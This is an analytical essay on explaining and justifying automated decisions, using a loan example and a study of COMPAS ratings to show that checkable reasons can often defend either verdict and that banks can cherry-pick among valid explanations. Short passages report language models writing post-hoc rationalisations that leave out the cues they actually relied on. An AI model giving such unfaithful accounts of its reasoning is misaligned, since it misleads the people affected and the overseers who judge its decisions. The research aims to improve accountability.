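# How almost any AI decision can be explained and justified, and what this means for accountability

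## Explanation, justification and rationalisation

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, or to produce scores that officials use to decide. Some of these systems are statistical models that turn facts about a person into a number, and others are language models that read an application and write a recommendation. Many are black boxes, meaning that even their developers cannot follow how an input becomes an output. European Union law gives people in certain cases a right to information about how such a decision was made, but the information usually comes from the organisation that made the decision. That organisation can often find a reason that is simple, true and easy to check but had nothing to do with the decision.

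Suppose that a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant, Anna, and that people at the bank then write three sentences about the refusal:

- "The model scored Anna low because of her postcode."
- "The bank's rules let it refuse anyone who spends over 40% of income on debt, and Anna spends 45%."
- "We refused you because you changed jobs twice in three years, and people who do that default more often than average."

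Suppose also that the bank runs Anna's form again with a postcode from a richer district, and the model approves it. The model still rejects the form with her own postcode and half the debt. Her job history was not on the form. An employee found it and the statistic a week later, after she complained.

An *explanation* is an account of what in the input or the model led to a decision, and only the sentence about the postcode is a correct one. A *justification* is a reason offered to show that a decision was acceptable, whether or not it produced the decision. The debt rule is a justification because it is true and relevant to whether an applicant can repay, but it made no difference here, since halving the debt would not have changed the outcome. A *rationalisation* is a justification that someone finds after the decision and presents as if it had produced it. The facts in the letter about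 job changes may all be correct, but the letter is wrong to say that the bank refused her because of them. If the bank had written that its model refused her on other grounds, but that her job history would also have worried a careful lender, it would have given a justification after the fact and labelled it honestly. A rationalisation can also be sincere, since an employee who assumes that the model must have picked up the job changes can write the same letter in good faith.

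Authors draw these lines in slightly different places. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes nearly the same distinction, in that a justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe how it came about. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), on reason-giving in law, treats an explanation as one part of a justification, because a full justification names the factors behind a decision and also says why the decision was right. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, chose the word "justification" because the decision-makers in their study also supply the reasons and want to defend themselves. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, keep the word for the larger question of whether using a model is defensible at all. They separate that from *recourse*,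 guidance on getting a better decision next time, and *contestability*, information sufficient to demand that the bank revoke the current decision. The difference matters to Anna because if she mistakes the debt rule for an explanation and pays off half her debt, the model will refuse her again.

Philosophers have an older pair of terms for the difference between explaining an act and justifying it. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne infection and donates blood because the service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to know explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have run a test without putting other patients at risk. They argue that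 people should want normative reasons from automated systems. An appeals court reviews the reasons that a trial judge wrote down, not what really moved her, which she may not know herself. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues similarly about credit scoring that a list of model weights is about as useful to a borrower as a record of firing neurons, which nobody expects a judge to supply.

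Much of this argument is right, because most people who ask why a bank refused them want to know whether it treated them properly, and a technical account of the model may not tell them. But the courtroom comparison has an exception. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of the trial judge taking a bribe would matter, however sound her written reasons were. Anna's postcode could be a similar exception. Seemingly neutral data can stand in for race, which is a *protected attribute*, a trait on which the law restricts decisions. If she suspects that the model marked her down for living where people of her race tend to live, the debt rule doesn't answer her complaint, which is about what caused the refusal.

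### Explanations made after the decision

When nobody can read the cause of a decision directly from the model, developers turn to *post-hoc explanations*. They generate these after the decision, by running a separate procedure or asking the model a further question. Most are local, meaning that they describe one decision rather than the model's general behaviour. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that these methods are attractive because they work in principle for any model and do not require the model's owner, such as a bank, to disclose it.

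*Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the result, as in "Your postcode contributed 60% to the refusal." SHAP, one of the best-known methods, uses a calculation from game theory, which Babic and colleagues explain with the example of a shared car. If Alice calls the car first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs $10 more. If Bob calls first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice $7.50 of the $20 fare and Bob $12.50. SHAP treats inputs like the passengers, averaging how much the score changes when the postcode is added to different combinations of the other inputs.

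A *surrogate model* is a simple model that developers build to imitate a complex one and show in its place. Its output might read: "For applicants like you, the score is roughly income minus twice the debt, and yours is too low." LIME, a widely used method, fits such a formula around a single case. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a black box has refused Steve a loan. LIME builds a linear model that would also refuse him, and Steve is given an explanation based on its weights, so a surrogate often looks like a feature attribution to the applicant. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a linear model can approximate a curved one only near a single point. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. That seems slightly too strong a description of the method, since a well-fitted local formula does track how the model responds to small changes near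 Steve's application, but it is a fair description of what a bank does when it passes the formula off as the way its model works.

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the decision: "You would have received the loan had your income been €10,000 higher." An algorithm typically finds it by searching for an application that is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the opposite result. According to Huang and Grote, the advantages include that the search takes little computation and that a layperson can understand the output. Some counterfactuals, however, give the applicant nothing she can act on. In Górski's example, a 55-year-old applicant learns that the bank would have approved someone of 50 or younger, when advice to cancel her credit cards might help her more. A counterfactual can also be true but omit what the applicant most needs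 to know. If an extra €10,000 of income would have outweighed Anna's bad postcode, the statement about her income is true, but it doesn't tell her that her postcode counted against her.

Language models need no separate tool to explain their recommendations, because they write the reasons themselves, either while working towards a recommendation or when someone asks afterwards: "I recommend refusal because the requested amount is high for this income." Such an explanation may not describe how the model reached its recommendation, even though it reads like a person recalling a decision. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), the model generates the explanation by the same process that generates its predictions, with no access to information about how the prediction came about. Even when an explanation mentions a factor, this does not show that the factor affected the decision.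 *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Grok 4.1 Fast, when assessing loan applications, sometimes noted applicants' demographics and added that they were irrelevant to underwriting. Only a test of the model's decisions can show whether the demographics shifted its recommendations.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Anna cannot tell from the three sentences which is the true explanation. The one about her postcode may well convince her least, since a postcode seems an odd reason to refuse a loan. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces its reader, and *faithfulness* is the degree to which it reflects what actually determined the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop conflating the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation,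 and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, presumably because the judge would ignore an implausible one.

They also describe an imaginary system that shows how easily a test can confuse the two properties. The system answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People do better at their task with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with a right answer. But the highlights don't show how the system reached any answer, so an explanation can help its users and still be unfaithful. Asking readers for their opinion is no better as a test, since a reader who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

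Researchers therefore measure faithfulness through proxies. One proxy deletes the inputs that an explanation names as decisive and checks whether the decision changes. Another checks whether a person, or a second model, can use the explanation to predict what the first model will do. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the conclusions vary with the task and the model. Results for language models are mixed so far. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) summarises experiments in which models relied on a hidden cue, left it out of their written reasoning and produced what it calls post-hoc rationalisations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the prediction proxy and finds that, when other models are given the best-performing models' explanations, they correct roughly a third of the predictions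 they got wrong without them. Both findings can hold because faithfulness comes in degrees. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, an explanation is simpler than the model and so loses something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which the two disagree. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Whether an explanation is enough depends on who gives it and to whom. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, in which everyone has the same aim, from *adversarial contexts*, in which the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposed interests. A developer who suspects that the bank's model relies on postcodes wants the true explanation, even if it is embarrassing, because she needs it to repair the fault. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer has a similar interest in helping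 the doctors who use it. Anna's complaint, however, sets her interests against the bank's. The bank is the *decision-maker*, the organisation that runs the system and answers for its decisions, and Anna is the *decision recipient*. She may use whatever the bank tells her against it, so the bank gains by telling her something she cannot contest.

Yet she can contest the decision, or do better next time, only if the explanation is true. Bordt and colleagues argue that trust also depends on honesty, and that honesty depends on the parties meeting again. People come to trust an expert whose explanations hold up over time, and an expert who wants to keep that trust has a motive to explain correctly. A bank has much less motive to explain correctly to someone it refuses once and never hears from again.

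Both contexts can exist within a single organisation. Górski reports that financial institutions with interpretable systems use that interpretability mainly to improve their models and support internal development. A development team could use the same tools to search honestly for faults, and the institution could then use them to produce the text of Anna's letter.

Even an honest developer's explanation can be uninformative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, insist that a developer cannot just invent an explanation, and then ask what even a correct one adds to a reader's knowledge. Once Anna knows the decision, she can rule out every model that would have decided otherwise, but a large set of possible models remains. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of this set, which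 is roughly how well its models can fit random noise. Common explanations fail this test when the set is broad to begin with. A counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and so is a SHAP explanation if the model could be any decision tree. These proofs do not depend on the developer's motives. An explanation becomes informative once the developer adds, for instance, that the tree is shallow, or in some cases that the same explanation holds for all applications close to Anna's. But Anna then has to take the bank's word for the added information or find someone who can check it, which was already her difficulty in an adversarial context.

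### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a narrower sense than in political speech, where the word often means little more than good conduct. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. In Anna's case the bank is the actor. She can question it but has little power to penalise it for a bad answer, so the forum that matters is more likely to be a court or a regulator, perhaps with help from an *auditor*, an outsider who examines the decisions or their explanations.

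Bovens's definition excludes much of what passes for accountability, such as publishing information that no particular body has to scrutinise. It also requires that sanctions be possible, though not that anyone impose them, and informal sanctions such as bad publicity count. Whoever is held to account must explain their conduct as well as justify it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen making a similar point, that holding someone to account includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". A bank that gives Anna only the debt rule has justified its decision but not explained it. If it cites her job changes, it appears to have done both.

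A court could check that letter and confirm that Anna changed jobs twice and that people who do so default more often. These checks would help distinguish proper refusals from improper ones only if such reasons were hard to find for an improper refusal. In the recidivism study of Zhou and Joachims, simple and checkable reasons existed for either decision in 68% of cases. Babic and colleagues could fairly reply that such reasons fall well short of what they mean by a justification, which has to defend how a system distributes benefits and harms among the people it affects. They doubt that anyone can automate this. But Anna's letter is about her own case, and it does little to show her or a court that the refusal was proper if the bank could have written an equally good letter for whatever its model decided.

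## How many decisions can be justified either way

Zhou and Joachims measured how often a decision-maker could write such a letter. They simulated four systems that rate people awaiting trial as low or high risk, including one that looks only at race. Then they counted the ratings that a decision-maker could defend with a simple statement that public records would confirm. The letter about Anna's job changes has the same form as those statements.

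They assumed that each defendant sees only his own rating and the reason given for it, since defendants may not know one another or may prefer to keep their criminal records private. They call this assumption a deliberate simplification and drop it in a second experiment, where they compare reasons across cases.

### The data and the four systems

The ratings come from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, uses it mainly when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes an investigation of the tool by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. The team matched the pretrial defendants among them to court and jail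 records, noted who was arrested again within two years, and published the files. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), this is perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness.

ProPublica's two-year file covers 7,214 people. Zhou and Joachims removed ordinary traffic offences, cases without a score, and cases where the charge and arrest were more than 30 days apart. That left 6,172 people, of whom 2,809 (45.5%) reoffended, according to Responsibly's *Demo*, a rerun of ProPublica's analysis in open-source software. Zhou and Joachims used 4,937 of the cases as a reference set to represent the public record, and the other 1,235 as test cases to represent new defendants.

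Each of the four systems labels every test case low or high risk:

- The original system uses COMPAS's own ratings.
- The racist system ranks defendants by race and labels one end of the ranking high risk.
- The oracle labels as high risk exactly those people who did go on to reoffend.
- The random system assigns the labels by chance.

The racist and random systems call the same proportion of people high risk as the original does.

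### What counted as a usable reason

A reason had to be simple, verifiable and relevant. It was simple if it named at most two features of the defendant, or three in a second run. It was verifiable if past public records confirmed it. It was relevant if the defendant had the features it named and it supported his rating. Zhou and Joachims assume that a reason with all three properties will satisfy the person who gets it.

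Every reason took the form "people with these features reoffend significantly more (or significantly less) than the whole group." The features came from six fields in the criminal record: the numbers of juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other juvenile offences, the number of prior convictions, and the degree (felony or misdemeanour) and description of the current charge. Zhou and Joachims left out age, sex and race, because a decision-maker who cited them would visibly be acting unethically or illegally. A reason could use one feature or a pair, so each defendant had up to 21 candidate reasons (six single features and fifteen pairs). Finding a reason requires only the defendant's record and the label to be defended, not access to the inner workings of the system that made the rating.

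A difference was significant if the interval around the group's reoffending rate did not overlap the interval for the whole reference set. An observed rate is partly luck, and the interval is roughly the range of underlying rates that the count does not rule out. Zhou and Joachims used 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which rely on exact probabilities and so also work for small groups. If the underlying rate were at the lower end of the interval, a count as high as the observed one or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, a count as low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time.

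Suppose five people in the reference set share some feature and all five reoffended. The lower end of their interval is the rate p for which p⁵ = 0.025, which is 47.8%. If the reference set has the same reoffending rate as the full data, its interval runs from about 44.1% to 46.9%. The two intervals do not overlap, so based on only five cases, a decision-maker could truthfully tell a sixth person with that feature that people like him reoffend significantly more than the whole group.

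The rule rejects some absurd claims. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) breaks down the defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, and only one of the Asian defendants among them had six or more prior offences. That defendant did not reoffend, while five of the six with shorter records did. The rule rejects the conclusion that a long record protects against reoffending, because the Clopper-Pearson interval for none out of one runs from 0% to 97.5% and so overlaps almost any other interval.

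### One record, two verdicts

Daniel is an invented defendant who has four prior convictions and now faces a misdemeanour charge. The numbers in this table are also invented, except for the size of the reference set and its approximate reoffending rate.

| Group in the reference set | People | Reoffended | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,937 | 2,247 | 45.5% | 44% to 47% |
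| Four prior convictions | 300 | 180 | 60% | 54% to 66% |
| Misdemeanour charge | 1,800 | 700 | 39% | 37% to 41% |
| Both | 80 | 42 | 52.5% | 41% to 64% |

If the system rates Daniel high risk, the county can write that people with four prior convictions reoffend significantly more than other defendants. If it rates him low risk, the county can write that people on misdemeanour charges reoffend significantly less. Daniel could check either letter against the public file and find it correct, even if the system had looked only at his race.

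The last row describes Daniel best because it covers people with both of his features. But its interval includes the rate for the whole group, so it supports neither rating. The template does not require anyone to mention this row, and a decision-maker who has to defend a rating would have no reason to.

Records like Daniel's were common in the real data. An earlier workshop version of the paper (Zhou and Joachims, 2022) plots every usable reason for ten defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk and ten it rated high risk. For the vast majority, some reasons lay above the overall reoffending rate and others below it.

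### The results

When reasons could use at most two features, 846 of the 1,235 test cases (68.5%) had a usable reason for either rating. The other 389 had usable reasons for only one rating. In the table, a rating is defensible if at least one usable reason supports it. The last column is derived from the paper's counts but does not appear in the paper.

| System | Reasons both ways | Only for the rating given | Only against it | Defensible ratings | Supported among the 389 one-sided cases |
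|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 846 | 284 | 105 | 91.49% | 73% |
| Racist | 846 | 243 | 146 | 88.17% | 62% |
| Oracle | 846 | 286 | 103 | 91.65% | 74% |
| Random | 846 | 182 | 207 | 83.23% | 47% |

The count of 846 is the same in every row because it depends only on the defendants' records. A decision-maker could rate these people at random and still defend every rating. This is also why the overall percentages are so close. A decision-maker could defend 88% of the ratings from a system that sorts people by race, about three percentage points less than for COMPAS.

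The systems differ more clearly in the one-sided cases, where usable reasons supported 73% of the original system's ratings, 62% of the racist system's and 47% of the random system's, about what tossing a coin would give. Requiring a checkable reason therefore preserves some information about the system, but in fewer than a third of the cases, and a defendant cannot tell whether his is one of them unless he runs the whole search himself. Even someone who knew the percentage of defensible ratings would need something to compare it with. The workshop version notes that an outsider in a real case might have no automatic search for reasons to work out how high or low the percentage could be.

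The racist system did better than chance in the one-sided cases, probably because race and reoffending are correlated in these data. In Responsibly's figures, 52% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the racist system rated Black defendants as high-risk, which the paper does not specify, its labels would often agree with reasons drawn from criminal records.

The oracle is right about everyone, whereas COMPAS, according to Larson and colleagues, predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time. Yet almost the same share of their decisions can be justified, 91.65% for the oracle and 91.49% for COMPAS. This is possible because the reasons are statements about groups, and a correct prediction about one person can go against the tendency of every group he belongs to. If a man with a clean record goes on to reoffend, the oracle will have rated him high risk, and there may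 be no reason available to justify that rating. COMPAS may have wrongly rated him low risk, and his clean record would be an excellent reason for doing so. The share of decisions that can be justified therefore doesn't measure whether the ratings are right.

Allowing a third feature made little difference. The number of cases with reasons both ways rose from 846 to 850, and the share of defensible ratings rose by less than half a percentage point for every system. Zhou and Joachims explain that more features allow more combinations but also divide the reference set into smaller groups, fewer of which pass the test.

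### Flukes and real associations

Zhou and Joachims say their method abuses the *multiple comparisons problem*. A test with a 5% error rate is rarely wrong when run once, but someone who runs many tests and reports only the successful ones will usually have at least one to report.

If criminal records had no connection with reoffending, each test would still find a significant difference 5% of the time. If the 21 tests for one defendant were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. With three features there are 41 candidate reasons, and the chance would be 88%. The result for the five reoffenders who shared a feature could be a fluke of this kind. At a reoffending rate of 45.5%, all the members of a five-person group will reoffend about 2% of the time, so a search through a hundred such groups should find about two where everyone reoffended.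 The charge description is likely to produce small groups because it names the particular offence.

Statisticians deal with this by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. Zhou and Joachims made no such correction, because a defendant who receives one reason cannot know how many others the decision-maker tried.

However, a rough calculation that is not in the paper suggests that flukes can't account for most of the 68%. To defend either rating using flukes alone, a decision-maker would need a false finding in each direction. If there were no real associations, 21 independent tests at the 5% level would supply both for only about 17% of defendants (1 − 2 × 0.975²¹ + 0.95²¹). Daniel's groups overlap, so the tests are not independent, but groups that share many members tend to err in the same direction, which should make opposite flukes rarer. The rule that intervals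 must not overlap is also stricter than an ordinary 5% test. And if flukes explained most of the cases, going from 21 candidates to 41 would probably have added more than four cases, even allowing for the smaller groups.

The rest must come from real associations that point in opposite directions for the same person, and some are easy to find in these data. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that the likelihood of reoffending rises with the number of prior convictions, until it is almost certain for people with more than 27. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* reports that, among defendants rated high risk, 46% of those with no prior offences reoffended, compared with 67% of those with at least one. The charge also seems to matter. Among men rated high risk with five or fewer prior offences, 52% of those arrested on misdemeanour charges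 reoffended, compared with 61% of those arrested for felonies.

These percentages cover only people whom COMPAS had rated high risk, and the audit searched for the groups with the most striking gaps, so the gaps among all defendants may differ. Still, they suggest how the 846 cases could arise without any statistical accident. When someone has a long record and a minor charge, or a clean record and a serious charge, there is a true reason for either decision.

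The study does not report how many of the 846 cases depend on flukes and how many on real associations, which matters to anyone hoping to fix the problem with better statistics. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of tests. With 21 tests, the interval for the whole reference set would widen to about 43% to 48%. Daniel's misdemeanour group would run from about 35% to 42%, and his prior-convictions group from about 51% to 68%. Neither would overlap the interval for the whole set, so the statistics in both letters would still pass. The correction would, however, eliminate the group of five reoffenders. A court that required it would remove many false statistics, but the decision-maker could still use true ones, which are just as unconnected to how the racist system rated Daniel.

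### How far the result reaches

The 68% depends on a lenient template. It compares the defendant with everyone in the reference set, though comparing him with people who closely resemble him would be more informative. It also sets no minimum for the size of the difference. If 990 of 2,000 people with some feature reoffended, the decision-maker could cite this to support a high-risk rating, although most of them did not reoffend. The reasons don't have to make sense either. The paper illustrates the template with the claim that people who face a felony charge and have two juvenile felony convictions are significantly *less* likely to reoffend, which most judges would want explained.

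A stricter standard would presumably lower the figure. For example, a rule could require the decision-maker to use the most specific group that contains, say, fifty people, which would stop the county from ignoring the last row of Daniel's table. Zhou and Joachims varied only the number of features, so their results don't show how much such a rule would help. One drawback is that honest decision-makers would more often have to admit that the records support neither rating.

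The experiment also uses only one dataset, in which nearly half the people reoffended, so reasons in both directions are fairly easy to find. In lending, where most people repay, refusals could be easier to justify than approvals. Suppose that 5% of 4,937 past borrowers defaulted. Under the same rule, if only two of them had some feature and both defaulted, that would be enough to justify refusing a new applicant with that feature. To justify approving someone, the bank would need a group of at least 82 past borrowers with no defaults. The share of applicants with good reasons on both sides might then be lower than 68%, but the bank would have little trouble defending its refusals, which are the decisions people complain about.

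Barenstein also found that ProPublica's two-year file wrongly includes 998 reoffenders. ProPublica collected records until the end of March 2016, so it could not follow people scored after 1 April 2014 for two full years. It dropped those who had not reoffended but kept those who had. As a result, the file shows a reoffending rate of 45.1%, which Barenstein's correction lowers to 36.2%.

The error may not change many of the comparisons that Zhou and Joachims rely on. If the people wrongly kept in the data resemble other reoffenders, they raise the rate in every group, and a group that was above the average stays above it. But the error shows a weakness in the idea of a verifiable reason. A defendant who looked up the rate for people like him would have confirmed the published figure, even though it was wrong. He could look it up only because Florida makes these records public, while Anna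 cannot look up her bank's past loans.

Another assumption is that any reason which meets the requirements will satisfy the person who gets it. The experiment had no human participants, so it could not test this. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) give some grounds for doubt in *Explaining Models*. They trained a model on the Broward County data and showed its predictions, with four styles of automatically generated explanation, to more than 160 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants considered some styles inherently less fair than others. Their judgements also depended on what they already thought about algorithmic decisions and about using race in them.

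One of the four explanation styles could reveal that changing a person's race would change the prediction. No reason built on Zhou and Joachims's template could reveal this, because the template excludes race. However, the participants in the Mechanical Turk experiment were not defendants, and they read explanations of the model, so the experiment doesn't show how a defendant would respond to a convenient statistic about other people. Even if defendants accepted only some reasons, the decision-maker could still search the usable reasons for the one that most people find fair.

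Zhou and Joachims suspect that the problem would be worse with richer data. They did not test this, and their results are mixed evidence for it. More fields would certainly produce more candidate reasons, since six fields give 21 reasons with at most two features and 50 fields would give 1,275. Each new field could also bring large groups with real differences, which combining the existing fields does not. But raising the limit from two features to three nearly doubled the candidates and hardly changed the outcome. The paper's example of richer data has fields that people may not be able to interpret directly, and a reason based on such a field would hardly count as simple. Their guess seems more plausible for a bank or an insurer that holds hundreds of fields a layperson would recognise, such as job changes or missed phone bills.

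There seems to be no published replication on other data. Zhou and Joachims released their code, and rerunning it with a multiple-comparisons correction would show how much of the 68% is due to chance. Some later work, such as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), deals with the related freedom to choose among several valid explanations of one model.

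## Why one decision has many valid explanations

An organisation can defend a decision with a statistic from public records, without describing the system that made it. A bank that has to explain its own model to Anna must tell her something true of that model, but it may still have a choice. If either a higher income or a better postcode would have got her the loan, both explanations are true and the bank can choose which one to send. This is *explanation multiplicity*, the existence of several valid explanations for one decision of one model.

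*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early proposal for this kind of explanation, points out that an applicant may have several ways to get a better outcome, and that a varied set of them may help her more than the single smallest change. If Anna had both statements, she could ask her employer for a raise and complain about the postcode. If the bank sends only one, it has in effect decided which of these she will think of. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan describe this as an unchecked power that decision-makers gain from any explanation that highlights only certain features.

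### Where the choice comes from

We can draw the decisions of a model with only two inputs, income and debt, as a map, with income along one edge, debt along the other, and a boundary between refusals and approvals. Each applicant is a point on the map. A counterfactual explanation is a route from her point across the boundary. A feature attribution describes how steeply the model's score changes around her point, or how her score compares with other people's. Many short routes usually cross the boundary, and which is shortest depends on how many euros of income count as much as one percentage point of debt. Real models often have dozens or hundreds of inputs, which allow many more routes.

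Bordt and colleagues call this *geometric ambiguity*. An explanation tool can use only the model's geometry, such as distances and slopes, and there is no mathematically unique way to calculate each input's contribution from these. They conclude that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision, even for an expert who inspects it. Tests can rule out some bad tools, such as those whose output doesn't depend on the model. But they think asking which of two reasonable tools is more correct is like asking which of two ways to cluster data is more correct.

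This is convincing about shares but less so about single facts. There is one answer to whether the bank's model would have approved Anna with a different postcode and everything else unchanged. The ambiguity arises because there are many such facts, and an explanation includes only one or two of them or compresses them into a ranking.

Explanation methods differ in which facts they use. LIME measures the slope near the applicant, SHAP compares her with other people, and counterfactual methods search for the boundary. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction by the same model, using Adult, a 1994 US census dataset that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the first of the 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to the ninth. The methods measure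 different properties of the model, so a specialist might call the comparison unfair, but Bordt and colleagues answer that this is their point, since the bank can choose which property to measure.

Even a single method has settings that change its answer. To work out what an input contributed, SHAP replaces it with values from other people's forms, so someone has to choose which people to use. Suppose the bank's score is a simple sum, and Anna gets 30 points for her income and −20 for her postcode. These numbers and the others in this table are invented.

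| Anna compared with | Their average income points | Their average postcode points | Attributed to her income | Attributed to her postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| Applicants from her district | 34 | −20 | −4 | 0 |

The top row explains why Anna scored lower than a typical applicant, and most of that difference comes from her postcode. The bottom row explains why she scored lower than her neighbours, and none of that difference comes from the postcode, because they all lose the same 20 points for it. Both explanations are correct because they concern different comparisons. Bordt and colleagues produce the same effect with an artificial dataset of two population groups, where changing the reference group moves almost the whole attribution from one feature to the other. They add that lending has no clear criteria for choosing the reference data.

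Some explanations change even when the settings stay the same. The number of combinations that SHAP has to average over doubles with each input added, so most tools take samples, for example by filling in missing values from 100 randomly chosen people. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran such tools on the same model and the same person. Their opening example uses German Credit, a dataset of about 1,000 German loan applicants, and a model that confidently refuses a loan to a woman named Alice. One run lists the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the three main factors, while another lists her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

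How often this happens depends heavily on the data. Hwang and colleagues trained one kind of neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 records, and found that the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A newer sampling method lowered this to 32.0%. But with the same kind of network on German Credit and a small diabetes dataset, the usual leading feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs, so Alice's case seems unusual.

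The attributed amounts hardly changed between runs. The order changed because several features had nearly equal shares, and an honest bank could tell the applicant that. It could also use a larger sample, but this takes a lot of computing time. With samples of 100, one set of explanations for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends publishing a measure of uncertainty with an attribution, such as how often each feature appears among the leading ones. But a bank that dislikes the leading feature can rerun the tool until a different one comes first, and an applicant who sees only the final ranking would not know.

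A stable explanation can still be a poor one. Hwang and colleagues also tested a version of SHAP that replaces the random sample with a compressed summary of the data. The explanations became much more consistent, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, their top three features differed markedly from those calculated with the full data in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

The bank also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a person. In a similar test on German Credit, for a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. Being able to choose the model is less useful to the bank once Anna has complained,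 because it can't change the model that refused her. It is more useful if the bank tries several models in advance and looks at the explanations each would produce.

### How much explanations disagree

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) reviews earlier comparisons of attribution methods. Neely and colleagues compared how six methods ranked the features of texts and found correlations between 0.19 and 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Krishna and colleagues found more agreement on tables of data, where methods shared between 79% and 100% of their top five features but agreed less about the order. They also interviewed practitioners, and 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The practitioners had no principled way to choose between methods, so they used whichever one they knew best.

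Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit dataset. We can't conclude much about accountability from this number alone, because many of the explanations could be variants of the same advice. It matters more whether the bank can avoid mentioning a particular feature.

Brughmans and colleagues trained two models on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 predictions by each model with ten counterfactual methods and two others, which gave 192,000 explanations. For random forests, an average of 99.6% of the features were missing from at least one counterfactual explanation of a prediction. A bank that wanted to keep a given feature out of an explanation could therefore almost always do so by switching to another published method, without tampering with any method.

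A high figure is partly to be expected, because counterfactuals usually mention only a few features and some features in any dataset have little influence on the model. But if a decision could not change without a change in a particular feature, that feature would appear in every valid counterfactual, so the result also implies that such features are very rare. The average was still 97% when Brughmans and colleagues looked separately at the four methods that search only for small changes, although methods with the same aim might be expected to leave less freedom.

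One example is a 26-year-old widow in the Adult data, listed as Native American or Alaskan. The model predicts that she earns less than $50,000. Nine of the ten methods found a change that would reverse the prediction. Four of these changes involved her race, two involved her sex and three involved neither. If this were a loan decision, a bank could give one of those last three as its explanation and never mention race or sex.

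The example also shows why an auditor should be careful with an explanation that does mention race. One method changed the widow's race, age, working hours and country of origin, and gave her a capital gain of $8,614. Two other methods found that the capital gain alone was enough to change the prediction. The change of race in the longer explanation was unnecessary, so it doesn't show that race influenced the prediction. A counterfactual that changes only race would be much stronger evidence.

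### What counts as cherry-picking

If many explanations are valid, a bank has to pick one, and it is not obvious when its choice becomes improper. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* offers a formal test, which has three parts:

- The *admissible set* contains every explanation that the chosen models and methods can produce for this applicant.
- A *utility function* gives each of them a score, for example by counting how many features it changes. A fixed rule breaks any ties.
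- The bank has cherry-picked if the explanation it reports ranks below first.

Motive is not part of the test, so a bank that sends the second-best explanation by mistake has also cherry-picked. The test assumes that the criterion is sensible and that the bank chose it before seeing the explanations.

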